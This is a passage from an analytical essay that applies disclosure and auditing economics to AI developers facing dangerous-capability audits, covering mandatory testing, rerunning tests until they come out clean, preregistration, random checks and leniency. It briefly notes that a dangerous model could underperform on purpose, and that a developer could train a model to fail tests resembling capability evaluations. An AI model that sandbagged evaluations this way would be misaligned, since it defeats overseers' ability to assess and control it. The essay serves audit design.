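In practice, developers usually know more than their auditors before testing begins, including how the previous version scored and what went into the training data. Bar-Gill and Porat study this situation using the example of a house that may have water beneath it. The owner has lived there for ten years and suspects that there is water, but a surveyor could tell her for certain. If she would have to show the survey to any buyer, she may prefer not to commission it. Buyers then can't distinguish her from owners who skipped the survey for innocent reasons, such as its price.

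In the developers' case, suppose that 80 of the 100 put the probability that their model is dangerous at 1 per cent and the other 20 put it at 21 per cent. The average is still 5 per cent. With a threshold of 10 per cent, the auditor would hold back the 20 if it knew what they suspected. But it knows only the average, so when all 100 truthfully say that they haven't tested, it clears them all. A test would reduce a suspicious developer's chance of clearance from 100 to 79 per cent, and an unsuspicious developer's only to 99, so the developers whose models are most likely to be dangerous have the most to lose from testing.

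A duty to disclose test results doesn't cover a suspicion, and a suspicion is hard to prove. But some of its causes leave records. An auditor can ask for the scores of earlier versions and for incident reports, and use them to set its initial belief for each developer separately. In the example, this would put the 20 above the bar, so they would need a test to get clearance.

### Adding a duty to test

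The obvious remedy is to require testing as well as disclosure. In the example with a 10 per cent bar, the auditor would then see 100 results, clear 95 models and hold back 5. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly regulate what firms find out, because the duty to disclose could then no longer discourage testing.

If developers must test but may keep the results to themselves, unravelling can still lead them to disclose the results. But developers who must disclose results and are not required to test may stop testing. A government that can pass only one of these rules at first should probably start with required testing.

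In practice, regulators can require only the tests they know how to describe. Polinsky and Shavell mention American rules under which bicycle makers had to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers had to expose a mattress to a flame of a set intensity for 30 minutes but didn't have to test whether the smoke was toxic. A rule for AI developers might similarly require forty attempts to break into a simulated network with a listed set of tools.

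A broad duty to disclose can discourage a developer from testing beyond a narrow list of requirements. If the list requires forty attempts and the developer has passed them all, a forty-first with better tools could only produce a result that it would have to report. Without the duty, its staff might have made that attempt out of curiosity. To counter this disincentive, the auditor has to update the list often, run further tests itself, or set a bar strict enough that passing the listed tests isn't sufficient.

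### Whether the extra testing is worth its cost

The discussion so far has assumed that tests are free and that more testing is always better. But in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) argues that voluntary disclosure leads sellers to acquire too much information. He distinguishes information that can raise an asset's value from foreknowledge, which changes only who gains from the sale. A seller who is allowed to hide bad news will pay for either kind, because a good report raises the price and a bad one can be hidden. Shavell concludes that sellers should have to disclose.

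The graded game shows where the excess comes from. Let the margin x again be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and let k be the cost of a test that reveals x, in the same units as the auditor's estimate.

Under a duty to disclose, a developer gets an estimate of 0.5 on average if it tests and 0.5 for certain if it doesn't, so no developer will pay anything for a test.

Under voluntary disclosure, the value of a test depends on whether other developers test. If nobody else tests, the auditor's estimate after silence is 0.5. A developer that tests will find a margin above 0.5 half the time and gain 0.25 on average when it does, so the test is worth 0.125. If everybody else tests, the estimate after silence is 0 and the test is worth 0.5. Every developer tests when k is below 0.125, and none does when k is above 0.5. Between those values, either outcome can be an equilibrium. *How to Sell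 Hard Information* (2020) describes an equilibrium without testing in a market where an intermediary charges a high fee to test an asset. The owner never pays the fee, and buyers treat silence as "no news".

When all developers test, their average estimate is still 0.5, so as a group they have spent k each and gained nothing. The auditor gains because its average squared error falls from 1/12, or about 0.083, to zero. If the public's loss equals that squared error, a test that costs 0.1 is a waste, yet every developer will run it, which is a simple case of Shavell's objection. If the auditor's errors hurt the public ten times as much, the same test is worth 0.83, well above its cost, but the duty to disclose would prevent it.

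Shavell's case for mandatory disclosure also depends on who profits from the information. As Bar-Gill and Porat explain, his model gives the seller all the bargaining power, so a seller who must disclose still keeps the full benefit of knowing more and investigates exactly when it is worthwhile. An AI developer doesn't get paid for making an auditor's estimate more accurate. Most of the benefit goes to people who might otherwise have suffered an attack. Too little testing for dangerous capabilities therefore seems a much bigger worry than too much.

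Polinsky and Shavell give a more mixed answer. In their model, testing costs differ across firms, and customers decide whether to buy. A firm values a test more under voluntary disclosure than under mandatory disclosure, because it can hide a bad result and because customers think worse of a firm with nothing to show. More firms therefore test, and more good news reaches customers. Under mandatory disclosure, customers also hear the bad news, and they don't unfairly think worse of firms that never tested.

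Two examples show that either rule can be better. Nine in ten customers value the product at 5, and the tenth values it at 7. The product causes harm of either 4 or 6. Testing costs half the firms 0.2 and the other half 1.

| | Harm is low with probability 0.8 | Harm is low with probability 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a test to the firm, mandatory disclosure | 0.22 | 0.175 |
| Value of a test to the firm, voluntary disclosure | 0.53 | 0.218 |
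| Firms that test, mandatory disclosure | the half with cheap tests | none |
| Firms that test, voluntary disclosure | the half with cheap tests | the half with cheap tests |
| Social welfare, mandatory disclosure | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Social welfare, voluntary disclosure | 0.70 | 0.163 |

In the first example, the same firms test under both rules, so the only effect of voluntary disclosure is that some customers unknowingly buy a product that harms them more than it is worth to them. In the second, the duty to disclose makes the test worth slightly less than it costs, so firms stop testing and customers don't learn of favorable results.

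The second result depends heavily on the numbers in the example. Voluntary disclosure is better by 0.013, and only because the cost of 0.2 lies between 0.175 and 0.218. Polinsky and Shavell say that they couldn't find a neat condition for when each rule is better. The gain in their example also comes entirely from good news, while an auditor of dangerous capabilities mostly needs to learn about bad news.

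Under voluntary disclosure, whether the auditor learns of bad results depends on how many developers can afford to test. Suppose 10 of 200 developers have dangerous models, and tests are too expensive for 100 of the 200, including 5 of those 10. If the other 100 test and the safe ones disclose their results, the silent group consists of the 100 untested developers and 5 that are hiding a bad result. Ten of these 105 developers, or 9.5 per cent, have dangerous models, so an auditor with a 10 per cent threshold clears the whole group.

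A duty to disclose therefore works better than voluntary disclosure when developers would test anyway, whether because the law requires it, the approval standard is strict, or they need the results for their own engineering. Voluntary disclosure works better when the standard is loose enough for an untested model to pass, most developers can test cheaply, and the auditor treats silence as a sign of bad results. Where a regulator can specify good tests, requiring both testing and disclosure works better than either approach, unless the tests cost more than the public stands to lose.

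Liability could make the choice between the two disclosure rules less important. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, if a firm must pay for all the harm its product causes, its customers don't care about the risk, so the two rules work equally well. If customers can take precautions, the firm wants to tell them bad news, because their precautions reduce the damages it owes. Liability for negligence alone doesn't help, since a firm that takes the required care pays nothing. An AI developer that expected to pay for every incident would have a similar reason to warn the auditor, up to the limit of what it could pay.

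Bar-Gill and Porat propose a compromise in which the seller must disclose what it knows, but only after the contract is final. The seller then has more reason to investigate than under ordinary mandatory disclosure, because bad news can no longer prevent the sale, and the buyer can still repair the fault. An AI auditor could likewise promise that a finding disclosed after clearance would lead to extra safeguards but never to withdrawal of the clearance. This might work for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but it would be of little use for one whose weights the developer has published. A promise to leave a seriously dangerous model on the market would also be hard to defend.

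### Choosing a test that a dangerous model can pass

A developer that must test and report the result may still be able to choose the test. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how much one person can gain by designing the evidence that another will see. Their example is a prosecutor who must report the full outcome of an investigation to a judge but decides what to investigate. The judge knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the prosecutor chooses the investigation that yields the most convictions, the judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants.

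In the audit version, 30 of 100 models are safe, and the auditor clears any model that is at least 50 per cent likely to be safe. It clears none without a test and 30 with a perfect test. The developer's best test passes all 30 safe models and 30 of the 70 dangerous ones. The auditor knows exactly how the test works, so it knows that a model that passes has an even chance of being safe, and it clears all 60, including the 30 dangerous ones. If the test passed one more dangerous model, a passing model would be less than 50 per cent likely to be safe, and the auditor would clear none.

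This test does not help the auditor. Without it, the auditor holds back all 100 models and is right about 70. With it, the auditor correctly clears 30 safe models and holds back 40 dangerous ones, so it is still right about 70.

The same thing happens with 20 dangerous models in 100 and a clearance bar of 10 per cent. The developer's best test passes the 80 safe models and about 9 dangerous ones, so it catches a dangerous model 56 per cent of the time. For the auditor, clearing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as holding back a safe one, so clearing those 9 is about as bad as holding back all 80 safe models. If only 5 of the 100 models are dangerous, the developer does best by running no test, as in the earlier example.

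Weak elicitation can produce a test of this kind. A model that can't break into a network will pass however hard the testers try, but a dangerous model may also pass if they don't try very hard. The developer can reduce the chance of catching a dangerous model by giving the testers fewer tools or less time. A real developer couldn't tune that chance to 56 per cent, but would know how to lower it.

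Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the developer starts out knowing no more than the auditor, that it can't hide or distort the result, and that the auditor sees how the test was designed. The auditor would be no better off if it couldn't see the design, because the developer would then choose a test that every model passes, and the auditor would learn nothing from a pass. A developer with a safe model wants the auditor to know how strong the test was.

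A stricter bar forces developers to choose better tests. If the auditor in the example with 20 dangerous models cleared only those with at most a 3 per cent chance of being dangerous, the developer's best test would have to catch 88 per cent of dangerous models, letting only 2 or 3 through. The auditor would have to commit to that bar in advance, because after seeing the results it would be tempted to clear any model under 10 per cent. *Test Design*, a paper on sellers who choose what information to provide, predicts that simple pass/fail certificates will dominate such markets and similarly finds that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard.

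The auditor could also avoid a sharp pass mark. In the graded form of the game, the developer's payoff is the auditor's estimate, and the average estimate is the same whatever test the developer designs. The developer therefore gains nothing from a slanted test, although it still has no reason to pay for a good one.

Some developers may want a tough test for commercial reasons. In *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer*, Gill and Sgroi (2011) model a firm that can have a product tested publicly before launch. They describe how passing a tough test has a strong positive effect on consumers. A developer that sells to banks or hospitals might value that effect enough to accept a higher risk of failing the test.

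### Running a test until it comes out clean

The developer can also weaken a good test by repeating it in private. Suppose one run flags a dangerous model with probability 0.8 and never flags a safe one. A developer with a dangerous model then has a 20 per cent chance of a clean result from a single run. If it can make five independent runs and report only the best, its chance of a clean result rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent.

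Suppose 20 of every 100 models are dangerous. An auditor that sees one clean run and believes it was the only one estimates a probability of just under 5 per cent that the model is dangerous, and clears it because that is below the 10 per cent threshold. If every developer has secretly run the test up to five times to get a clean result, the true probability is about 14 per cent, and the auditor clears about 13 of the 20 dangerous models. With up to two runs, the probability would have stayed below the threshold, but with up to three it would have been almost 11 per cent.

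An auditor that suspects developers of repeating the test will stop clearing models based on one clean run. The 80 developers with safe models then lose the clearance they would have received if the auditor could have watched them run the test once.

Developers could respond by showing more clean runs. Suppose a dangerous model produces a clean run one time in five. If its developer had to report all of five runs, they would all be clean only about once in 3,000 times. But five clean reports are much weaker evidence if the developer may have left out twenty other runs. Even so, a developer that knows its model is dangerous has to pay for five runs, on average, to get each clean one, which is five times as many as a developer with a safe model. Requiring a large number of clean runs can therefore deter it.

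To deter a developer that knows its model is dangerous, the auditor has to ask for so many clean runs that producing them from a dangerous model would cost more than clearance is worth. A safe developer then pays at least a fifth of the value of clearance, however cheap each run is, because the auditor has to ask for more runs when they are cheaper.

Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, reaches a similar conclusion in a more general model, where a biased researcher can choose which of a series of results to report. When the receiver can't observe how much research took place, the researcher has to do more of it, ends up disclosing everything and is worse off than if the receiver could observe it. Society may still benefit from the extra research, so a rule that forces researchers to disclose all their results can do harm. Henry also identifies cases where the researcher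 withholds evidence, and such a rule looks more attractive in those cases.

Repeated runs of an AI test are seldom fully independent. If a model fails to break in because the testers gave it poor tools, it will probably fail again with the same tools, so repetition adds little. But the developer can also change the prompts, the time limit or the model version, and report the combination that gave the lowest score. It may also have honest reasons to repeat a run, such as a crash in the test software.

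### Registering tests before running them

The numbered register that lets an auditor treat missing results as failures also deals with much of this. The developer would enter each test before the first run, along with the model version, the tools, the number of runs and what counts as a failure. Drug companies register clinical trials for similar reasons.

Registration lets a safe developer make its case cheaply. In the example, one registered clean run puts the probability of danger at just under 5 per cent, and the developer doesn't need to pay for dozens more to show that it hasn't selected which results to report. The auditor can also see from the registry entry how strong the test is and object to weak elicitation before anyone knows the result.

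A developer might still run a test privately first and register it only if the model passes. If the runs are independent, this does less damage than it seems to, because a dangerous model that passed the private run still has only a 20 per cent chance of passing the registered one. The private run is a problem when the developer uses it to find conditions under which a dangerous model looks safe and then registers those conditions. The auditor can prevent this by choosing some of the conditions itself after the developer has registered the test.

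A developer can also get a second try by slightly changing a model that failed and registering it as a new version. If the new version passes, the change may have removed the dangerous ability, or the run may have been lucky. The register should therefore link each version to its predecessors, and the auditor can ask for several clean runs from any model whose predecessor failed.

Registration, like a duty to disclose, can discourage testing, because a developer can't hide the result of a registered test. If the chance that a model is dangerous is put at 5 per cent, and the auditor clears any model below 10 per cent, the developer would rather register no tests. The auditor therefore has to specify which tests must be registered, or refuse to clear a model without them. It also needs a way to find unregistered runs, such as checking records of computer use, and has to decide whether routine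 automated tests during training count. If it asks for all of them, it may receive thousands of entries, more than it has time to read.

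## Theory of an auditor who can check

Besides reading what a developer shows them, many auditors can search test logs, question staff or run the model again. These checks take time and may miss a hidden finding, but the prospect of being checked changes what a developer can gain by staying silent.

### When honesty pays

Suppose clearance is worth G to a developer, but the developer has a finding that would lead the auditor to deny it. If the developer discloses the finding, it gets nothing. If it stays silent, the auditor checks it with probability q, and a check uncovers the finding with probability d, the detection power. If the finding is uncovered, the developer forfeits G and incurs a penalty F. Otherwise, the auditor clears it.

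On average, hiding brings in (1 − qd)G and costs qdF. Honesty pays when the cost is at least as large as the gain, which rearranges to

q·d·(G + F) ≥ G.

If G is 100 and F is 400, the product of q and d has to be at least 0.2.

| Detection power d | Share of silent developers to check if F = 400 | Penalty needed if the auditor checks everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 per cent | 25 |
| 0.5 | 40 per cent | 100 |
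| 0.2 | 100 per cent | 400 |
| 0.1 | impossible | 900 |

If developers face no penalty for hiding a finding beyond losing clearance, they will be honest only if the auditor checks every developer that reports nothing and never misses a finding. A developer that is caught ends up no worse off than if it had disclosed the finding, so any chance of escaping detection makes hiding worthwhile.

In theory, a large penalty can make up for a weak check, but a company can't pay more than it has, and a check can produce a false accusation. Suppose this happens in 2 per cent of checks on honest developers. With d at 0.5, q at 0.4 and F at 400, an honest developer loses 4 on average. With d at 0.1, q at 1 and F at 900, it loses 20, a fifth of what clearance is worth.

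An auditor may also find the danger without finding proof that the developer concealed it. If the auditor reruns a test and the model breaks into a network, the developer can say it never saw such a result. Suppose the auditor checks every developer, finds the danger in 50% of cases, and finds proof that the developer knew about it in 10%. A developer that hides the danger then loses 0.5 × 100 + 0.1 × 400 = 90 on average, less than the 100 it would lose by disclosing. Enforcing a penalty for concealment therefore depends on access to the developer's records as well as its model.

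The rule could instead penalise a developer for any danger it failed to report, whether or not it knew of the danger. This would also encourage developers to test. Suppose an untested model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. If the penalty applies only to proven concealment, the developer expects to lose 2.5 by not testing and 4.5 by testing and hiding a bad result. If the penalty applies to every unreported danger, it expects to lose 12.5 by not testing and 5 by testing and disclosing honestly, so it would pay up to 7.5 for the test. But a careful developer could then pay a large penalty for a danger that its tests missed.

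### What detection power depends on

An auditor needs data and computing power as well as access to the model, though developers and auditors mostly argue about access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far each can replace the others. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three simulated audits, varying how many of the model's internal layers a probe could read, how many queries it could make and how large it was.

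One task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, and data and computing power mattered more than access. The second was to determine whether a developer had reported the model's real answer to a query or substituted its answer to a different input. Access was decisive for this task. The third was to tell whether a language model was lying. The first hidden layer that a probe could read made the crucial difference, while extra data and computing power helped modestly.

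An auditor that can't get deep access may therefore be able to raise d by asking for more queries and more computing power. This seems to work least well against manipulated evidence, where a strategic developer is the main worry. However, the experiments differ considerably from the disclosure game. Two of the three tasks used small classifiers, better probes might do more with the same resources, and no task involved looking for a result that the developer already had.

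What an auditor can check also depends on time and scope. According to Goyal and colleagues, three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

An employee who might speak up also raises the chance of exposure. If the auditor's checks have an overall probability of 0.1 of uncovering a hidden finding, and an employee independently reveals it with probability 0.12, the chance that it comes out in at least one of these ways is about 0.21. That is just high enough to make the developer honest when F is 400.

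### The temptation to stop checking

Economists call models of this kind costly state verification. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2020) traces the approach to a 1979 paper by Townsend. One party knows how well it has done, and the other can find out only by paying for a check. In the simplest version, the best contract resembles a loan in which the investor checks only those who say they can't pay the agreed sum.

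The investor has to promise this in advance, but has a reason to break the promise once it works. If the threat of checks makes every developer honest, the checks never find anything, and an auditor that pays 5 for each would save money by stopping. Developers can foresee this, so they won't all be honest.

Suppose that catching a developer is worth 100 to the auditor, that a check costs 5, and that d is 0.5. If a share s of silent developers are concealing something, a check is worth 50 × s on average, which covers its cost when s is at least 10 per cent. If s were lower, the auditor would stop checking, and every developer with a bad finding would hide it. If s were higher, the auditor would check every silent developer, and those with bad findings would do better to disclose them. In equilibrium, 10 per cent of silent developers are concealing something, and the auditor checks 40 per cent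 of silent developers, which leaves a developer with a bad finding indifferent between hiding and disclosing it.

The comparison below assumes that 20 of 100 developers have such a finding and that each one that stays hidden does 100 of damage.

| | Auditor cannot commit | Auditor commits to checking 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that hide a finding | 8.9 | 0 |
| Silent developers | 88.9 | 80 |
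| Cost of checks | 178 | 160 |
| Findings that stay hidden | 7.1 | 0 |
| Damage plus cost of checks | 889 | 160 |

(To break the developers' indifference, the auditor would have to commit to a checking rate slightly above 40 per cent.) Commitment avoids more than four-fifths of the loss, although the auditor makes fewer checks and catches nobody.

A higher penalty doesn't reduce concealment when the auditor can't commit. Raising F to 900 halves the rate of checking needed to deter developers, so the auditor checks 20 per cent of them, and 10 per cent of silent developers still conceal something. That share depends only on what makes a check worthwhile to the auditor. Better detection reduces it, to about 6 per cent if d is 0.8. If d is 0.2, a check is worthwhile only when 25 per cent of silent developers are concealing something. Only 20 of the 100 developers have anything to conceal, so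 the auditor never checks and must again clear either all silent developers or none.

An auditor might commit itself to checking through a budget that it can spend only on checks, a legal minimum number of checks, or a lottery that somebody else runs. A bonus for each catch would instead make checks more attractive after the fact.

An auditor that commits to a fixed rate of checking can't adjust it in response to anything it later learns about where to look. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) studies this trade-off for an overseer of financial auditors. In the model, an auditor who makes little effort is more likely to approve a false report. The overseer either gets a private signal about whether an approval was wrong and then decides how hard to look, or has no signal but commits to a level of checking before the auditor starts work. The overseer prefers to decide after the signal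 only if the signal is informative enough, and expensive checks make committing in advance more attractive.

If both of the paper's measures of incentives are set to one half, an overseer without a signal detects 24 per cent of wrong approvals if it can't commit and 29 per cent if it can. An overseer that always knew which approvals were wrong would detect half of them and put no effort into checking the correct ones. The model covers an auditor's effort but not hidden findings. It also compares two extremes, while an AI auditor could commit to a minimum rate of checks and use the remaining checks to follow its leads.

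### When evidence makes commitment unnecessary

An auditor's commitment matters less when the developer has verifiable evidence. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) finds that, under certain conditions, the auditor gains nothing by committing in advance to how it will respond to each disclosure.

In their example, a professor negotiates pay with a dean, who wants the salary to match the professor's value. Half of professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average, a quarter can prove they are worth 90, and a quarter have evidence that they are worth only 30. Professors with bad evidence keep quiet, so the dean pays every silent professor 50, the average value of the silent group. To get the bad evidence, the dean would have to promise more than 50 to those who show it. But the dean wants the evidence so as to pay them less, so making that promise would be worse for the dean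 than not having the evidence.

An auditor that estimates a developer's margin is in the same position. It could persuade developers to hand over bad findings by promising them a higher estimate than silent developers get, but that would defeat the purpose. Hart and colleagues require the following:

1. Whatever it knows, the developer wants the highest possible estimate.
2. The auditor can choose any point on a scale and wants to be as close as possible to the right one.
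3. The developer's evidence is verifiable, and it can show all or any part of it at no cost.
4. If the whole truth would serve the developer as well as part of it, the developer tells the whole truth, and there is always a tiny chance that it does so anyway.

The last condition excludes equilibria in which nobody shows anything because the auditor would respond to good evidence with far-fetched suspicion.

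The graded form of the disclosure game meets these conditions, but the yes-or-no form violates the second. Glazer and Rubinstein had earlier shown that when a decision-maker can only accept or reject, some equilibrium without commitment gives the same outcome as the best rule it could commit to. Hart and colleagues point out that the game may also have other equilibria, and that there is no good reason to expect the best one. This difficulty arises in the case of 100 developers, 5 of which have dangerous models, where either all the safe developers disclose or none do.

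Hart and colleagues also discuss a defendant's right to remain silent, which in the United States bars judges and juries from holding silence against the defendant. They argue that this rule makes verdicts less accurate in their model. An audit contract that required the auditor to ignore missing results would likewise make the auditor's conclusions less accurate.

*Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) extends the result to several parties that compete for a decision. The paper solves a separate game of the graded kind for each party, and some parties may want a high estimate while others want a low one. Each party must be able to present all its evidence, the parties' private information must be independent, there can be no payments, and the decision-maker's payoff must be a weighted sum of the parties' payoffs. Under these conditions, neither commitment nor randomisation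 helps the decision-maker, and no party has to guess what the others know.

AI developers use similar methods and hardware, so their findings are probably not independent. If three of them disclose that models of a certain size can break into networks, the auditor has reason to suspect a fourth that says nothing about a similar model. Ben-Porath and colleagues note that in such cases a decision-maker should use one party's report to keep another honest.

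They also warn that their result on commitment doesn't carry over to costly checks. An auditor wants to lower its estimate when a developer withholds evidence, so it doesn't need to commit to doing so in advance. But it would rather not pay to check a developer that is silent and probably honest. An auditor that can't commit should therefore put as much of the burden of proof as possible on developers and save its checks for things they can't prove, such as the absence of further test results.

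Erlanson and Kleiner work out the best use of checks when the decision-maker can commit to a rule in advance but can't impose fines. One of their examples is a merger review, where companies claim that merging will make them more efficient. The European Commission could assume a standard gain for companies that make no detailed claim, discount detailed claims by the cost of checking them, and check only those that would change its decision.

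An auditor of AI developers could likewise assume a standard margin for a developer that gives no details. It would slightly discount a more favourable claim and check it only if the claim would change the decision. In the main version of the model, the auditor checks every decisive claim and the check always reveals the truth, as the honesty condition requires when F is zero. Developers in this model do report what they know, but their reports are cheap talk that the auditor verifies.

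### Letting a developer come forward

A developer that has hidden a finding may later want to report it. If it does, it forfeits G and pays a reduced penalty, r. If it stays silent, it expects to lose qd(G + F). It therefore comes forward when

G + r ≤ q·d·(G + F).

With G at 100, F at 400, q at 0.6 and d at 0.5, the right-hand side is 150, so r can be as high as 50. If the auditor checks only 40 per cent of silent developers, r must be zero. If it checks 20 per cent, the right-hand side is 50, and the developer discloses only if it can keep at least half the value of clearance, perhaps through a release with strict conditions. Leniency can't replace checks, because a developer that expects no checks has no reason to accept even a small loss.

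Kaplow and Shavell made the general case in 1994 for leniency towards offenders who report themselves. If these offenders pay about what they would expect to pay by staying silent, deterrence is as strong as before and the authorities save the cost of investigating them. For an AI auditor, the larger benefit is probably information. Checks with q at 0.6 and d at 0.5 uncover 30 per cent of hidden findings, but a well-set r can lead developers to disclose all of them, and sooner.

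Developers may hide their findings if the offer stays open after the auditor announces its checks. Suppose r is 50 and a developer can wait to see whether the auditor has picked it for a check. It keeps G if it isn't picked, and reports and loses 150 if it is. With q at 0.6, it loses 90 on average by waiting and 100 by disclosing at the start, so it will wait. The auditor can prevent this by closing the offer before it announces its checks, or by charging more than about 67 to developers that report afterwards.

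The figure for r also has to include costs that the auditor doesn't set. If a late report would become public and cost the developer 70 in sales, r can't be as low as 50, even with no penalty. The auditor would have to keep the report confidential, check more often or ask the government for a higher F.

### Where to aim the checks

An auditor usually can't check every area. Suppose a developer has a bad finding in each of ten areas, G and F apply to each area separately, and the auditor has time to check four. If the auditor announces which four it will check, the developer discloses those findings and hides the other six. If the auditor picks four at random instead, q is 0.4 for each area, and with d at 0.5 the developer does better by disclosing all ten findings.

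A random draw can also spread the checks too thinly. If d is 0.3, the product of q and d falls to 0.12, and the developer hides all ten findings. Under the published list, it would have disclosed four. The auditor does best in this case by announcing six areas and drawing four of them at random to check, which gives exactly 0.2 (4/6 × 0.3), enough to make disclosure worthwhile in all six.

Truong, Wang and colleagues make a related argument for random tests in *Strategic Evaluation*, but the developers in their model decide what to train for and have no findings to disclose. An evaluator wants models to do well on every task that matters to society but knows only some of those tasks. If it publishes a fixed set of tasks, developers have no reason to work on anything else. If it draws a task at random from a private set, a developer does best by training for every task it thinks might come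 up, which can include tasks the evaluator doesn't know about. The closer the developer's guesses are to society's priorities, the smaller the maximum loss to society.

Repeated testing gradually reveals the private set. With 100 relevant tasks and 10 revealed in each round, the paper's upper limit on the loss reaches half its maximum after ten rounds. Revealing fewer tasks slows this process but makes scores noisier, so Truong and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep adding new kinds of tasks. They assume that the evaluator acts in society's interest and the developer wants high scores. But in a test for dangerous capabilities, a developer wants a low score, and it could prepare for an unknown test by training the model to do badly on anything that resembles such a test.

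Privacy rules can also make some kinds of harm easier to observe than others. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) considers audits that publish harm statistics with random noise added, so that nobody can work out whether a particular person's record is in the data. The total privacy budget is fixed, so a more accurate figure for one kind of harm means a less accurate one for another. The auditor first commits to how it will divide accuracy and follow-up work among the harms, and the developer then puts its safety effort where the auditor can see best.

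In the worked example, three kinds of harm start out equally large, but the first matters three times as much to society as each of the others. When the auditor treats them equally, the developer reduces each to 0.84 of its original size. When the auditor concentrates on the first, the developer reduces that one to 0.69 and the other two only to 0.95. This lowers total harm, weighted by importance, from 4.19 to 3.97, because the extra reduction in the first kind outweighs the added harm from the other two.

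Burnat and Davidson prove that the developer's response makes things worse in a simple symmetric case, and find that it can improve or worsen things in other cases. They tested their method for improving the allocation only on synthetic data. The developer in their model chooses how much harm to prevent and has no private test results to reveal. The closest parallel for disclosure is an auditor that announces where it will follow up, which shows developers where hiding findings is safest.

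Another approach is to get developers to act on what they know without telling the auditor. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) models a regulator that charges a fee to enter the market and offers licences whose value depends on test results. Suppose the fee is 100, and the licence is worth 120 after a clean result and nothing otherwise. A developer that puts its chance of a clean result at 95 per cent expects the licence to be worth 114, which is more than the fee, so it enters. A developer that puts its chance at 50 per cent expects the licence to be worth 60 and stays out, which reveals something about the finding it kept to itself.

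The main theorem says that such a scheme can admit every developer that meets a standard and keep out every one that fails it if and only if any random mix of failing models also counts as failing and the set of failing models includes its boundary. Mathematicians call a set of probability distributions with both properties a credal set.

Checklists usually break this rule. Suppose a checklist allows a model to give dangerous help in at most 10 per cent of cyber tests and 10 per cent of biology tests. Model A gives such help in 18 per cent of cyber tests and no biology tests, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. But a developer that sends each request to A or B at random gets 9 per cent on both tests and passes, even though an attacker who keeps trying will soon reach the model that helps. If the regulator tightened the standard to exclude the mix, it would also exclude an ordinary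 model that scores 9 per cent on both.

Singh and colleagues assume that developers know how their models will score and care only about average profit. The regulator must also be able to run tests that the developer can't distort. If a dangerous model can underperform on purpose, its developer will expect a clean result and enter.

### What developers learn about the auditor

The honesty condition depends on the q that developers expect, and they may have to guess it from experience. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) studies a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector's capacity to audit is constrained. A constrained inspector audits at a low fixed rate, while a functioning one can raise its rate with more effort. Both sides see whether an audit takes place, and each time none does, the firm becomes more confident that the inspector is constrained.

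Suppose developers believe there is a 20 per cent chance that an auditor is short-staffed. A short-staffed auditor checks 10 per cent of silent developers, and a well-staffed one checks 50 per cent. A silent developer then expects a 42 per cent chance of being checked, just above the 40 per cent needed for honesty when d is 0.5 and F is 400. If one release passes without a check, the developer uses Bayes' rule to raise its estimate that the auditor is short-staffed to 31 per cent. The expected chance of a check falls to about 38 per cent, below the threshold, so the developer does better by hiding its next bad finding.

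This is a simplified version in which the developer looks only one release ahead. In Lukyanov's full model, both sides care about the future, and a detected violation ends the relationship. He shows that a long enough run without audits leads every firm that weighs its options to violate the rules, even though a functioning inspector is trying as hard as it can. A clean audit can interrupt this because it shows that the inspector can act.

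Spreading capacity more evenly also helps. If a short-staffed auditor could manage 30 per cent and a well-staffed one only 45 per cent, the initial expectation would still be 0.42, but it would fall below 0.4 only after three missed checks. Lukyanov finds a similar benefit from raising the minimum rate while keeping the average the same, although he doesn't show that violations would start later. His theorem describes what happens after a long silence but not how often one occurs, and for patient firms the silence may have to be very long. In his model, the firm chooses whether to comply and has no evidence to disclose. Still, a new AI auditor with few staff would do well to publish the number of checks it completes, including those that find nothing.

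It is less clear whether an auditor should be equally open about its standard. Matsuno (2026), in *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma*, models a financial auditor who knows the right value for an asset and a manager who wants to report the highest value the auditor will accept. In his example, the right value is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 9. The auditor loses the square of the error if it accepts a report and loses 1 if it rejects it, so it accepts any report within 1 of the right value.

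If the auditor reveals the exact right value, the manager reports 1 more, and the auditor loses 1 every time. If the auditor says nothing, the manager does best by reporting 8, which the auditor rejects three-quarters of the time, for an average loss of 0.83. If the auditor reveals only whether the value lies between 1 and 3, 3 and 5, 5 and 7, or 7 and 9, the manager reports the middle of the range. The auditor then accepts every report and loses 0.33 on average. The auditor in this model can't commit to how it will communicate or what it will accept, but anything it says must be true.

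An AI auditor might similarly be vague about its clearance bar. If a developer thought the bar was equally likely to be anywhere, the developer's chance of clearance would rise in proportion to the auditor's confidence. The developer would then gain nothing from a slanted test, as in the graded form of the game. But a vague bar makes it harder for a safe developer to know how much evidence it needs.

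Matsuno assumes that the manager has no private information, so his model can't show whether vagueness would lead developers to disclose hidden findings. The argument for secrecy also doesn't extend to q and F. The frequency of checks and the size of the penalty can deter developers only if they know them, so the auditor should publish both and keep secret only which developers and tests it has drawn.

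## Laboratory experiments on disclosure

Unravelling requires auditors to infer bad news from silence and developers to expect that inference. Economists have tested whether people behave this way by paying them to play disclosure games in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows exactly what each sender is withholding.

### Guessing what silence hides

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), a sender saw a secret number and could show it to a receiver or withhold it, but couldn't lie about it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more when the receiver guessed higher, so the secret number corresponds to the margin x.

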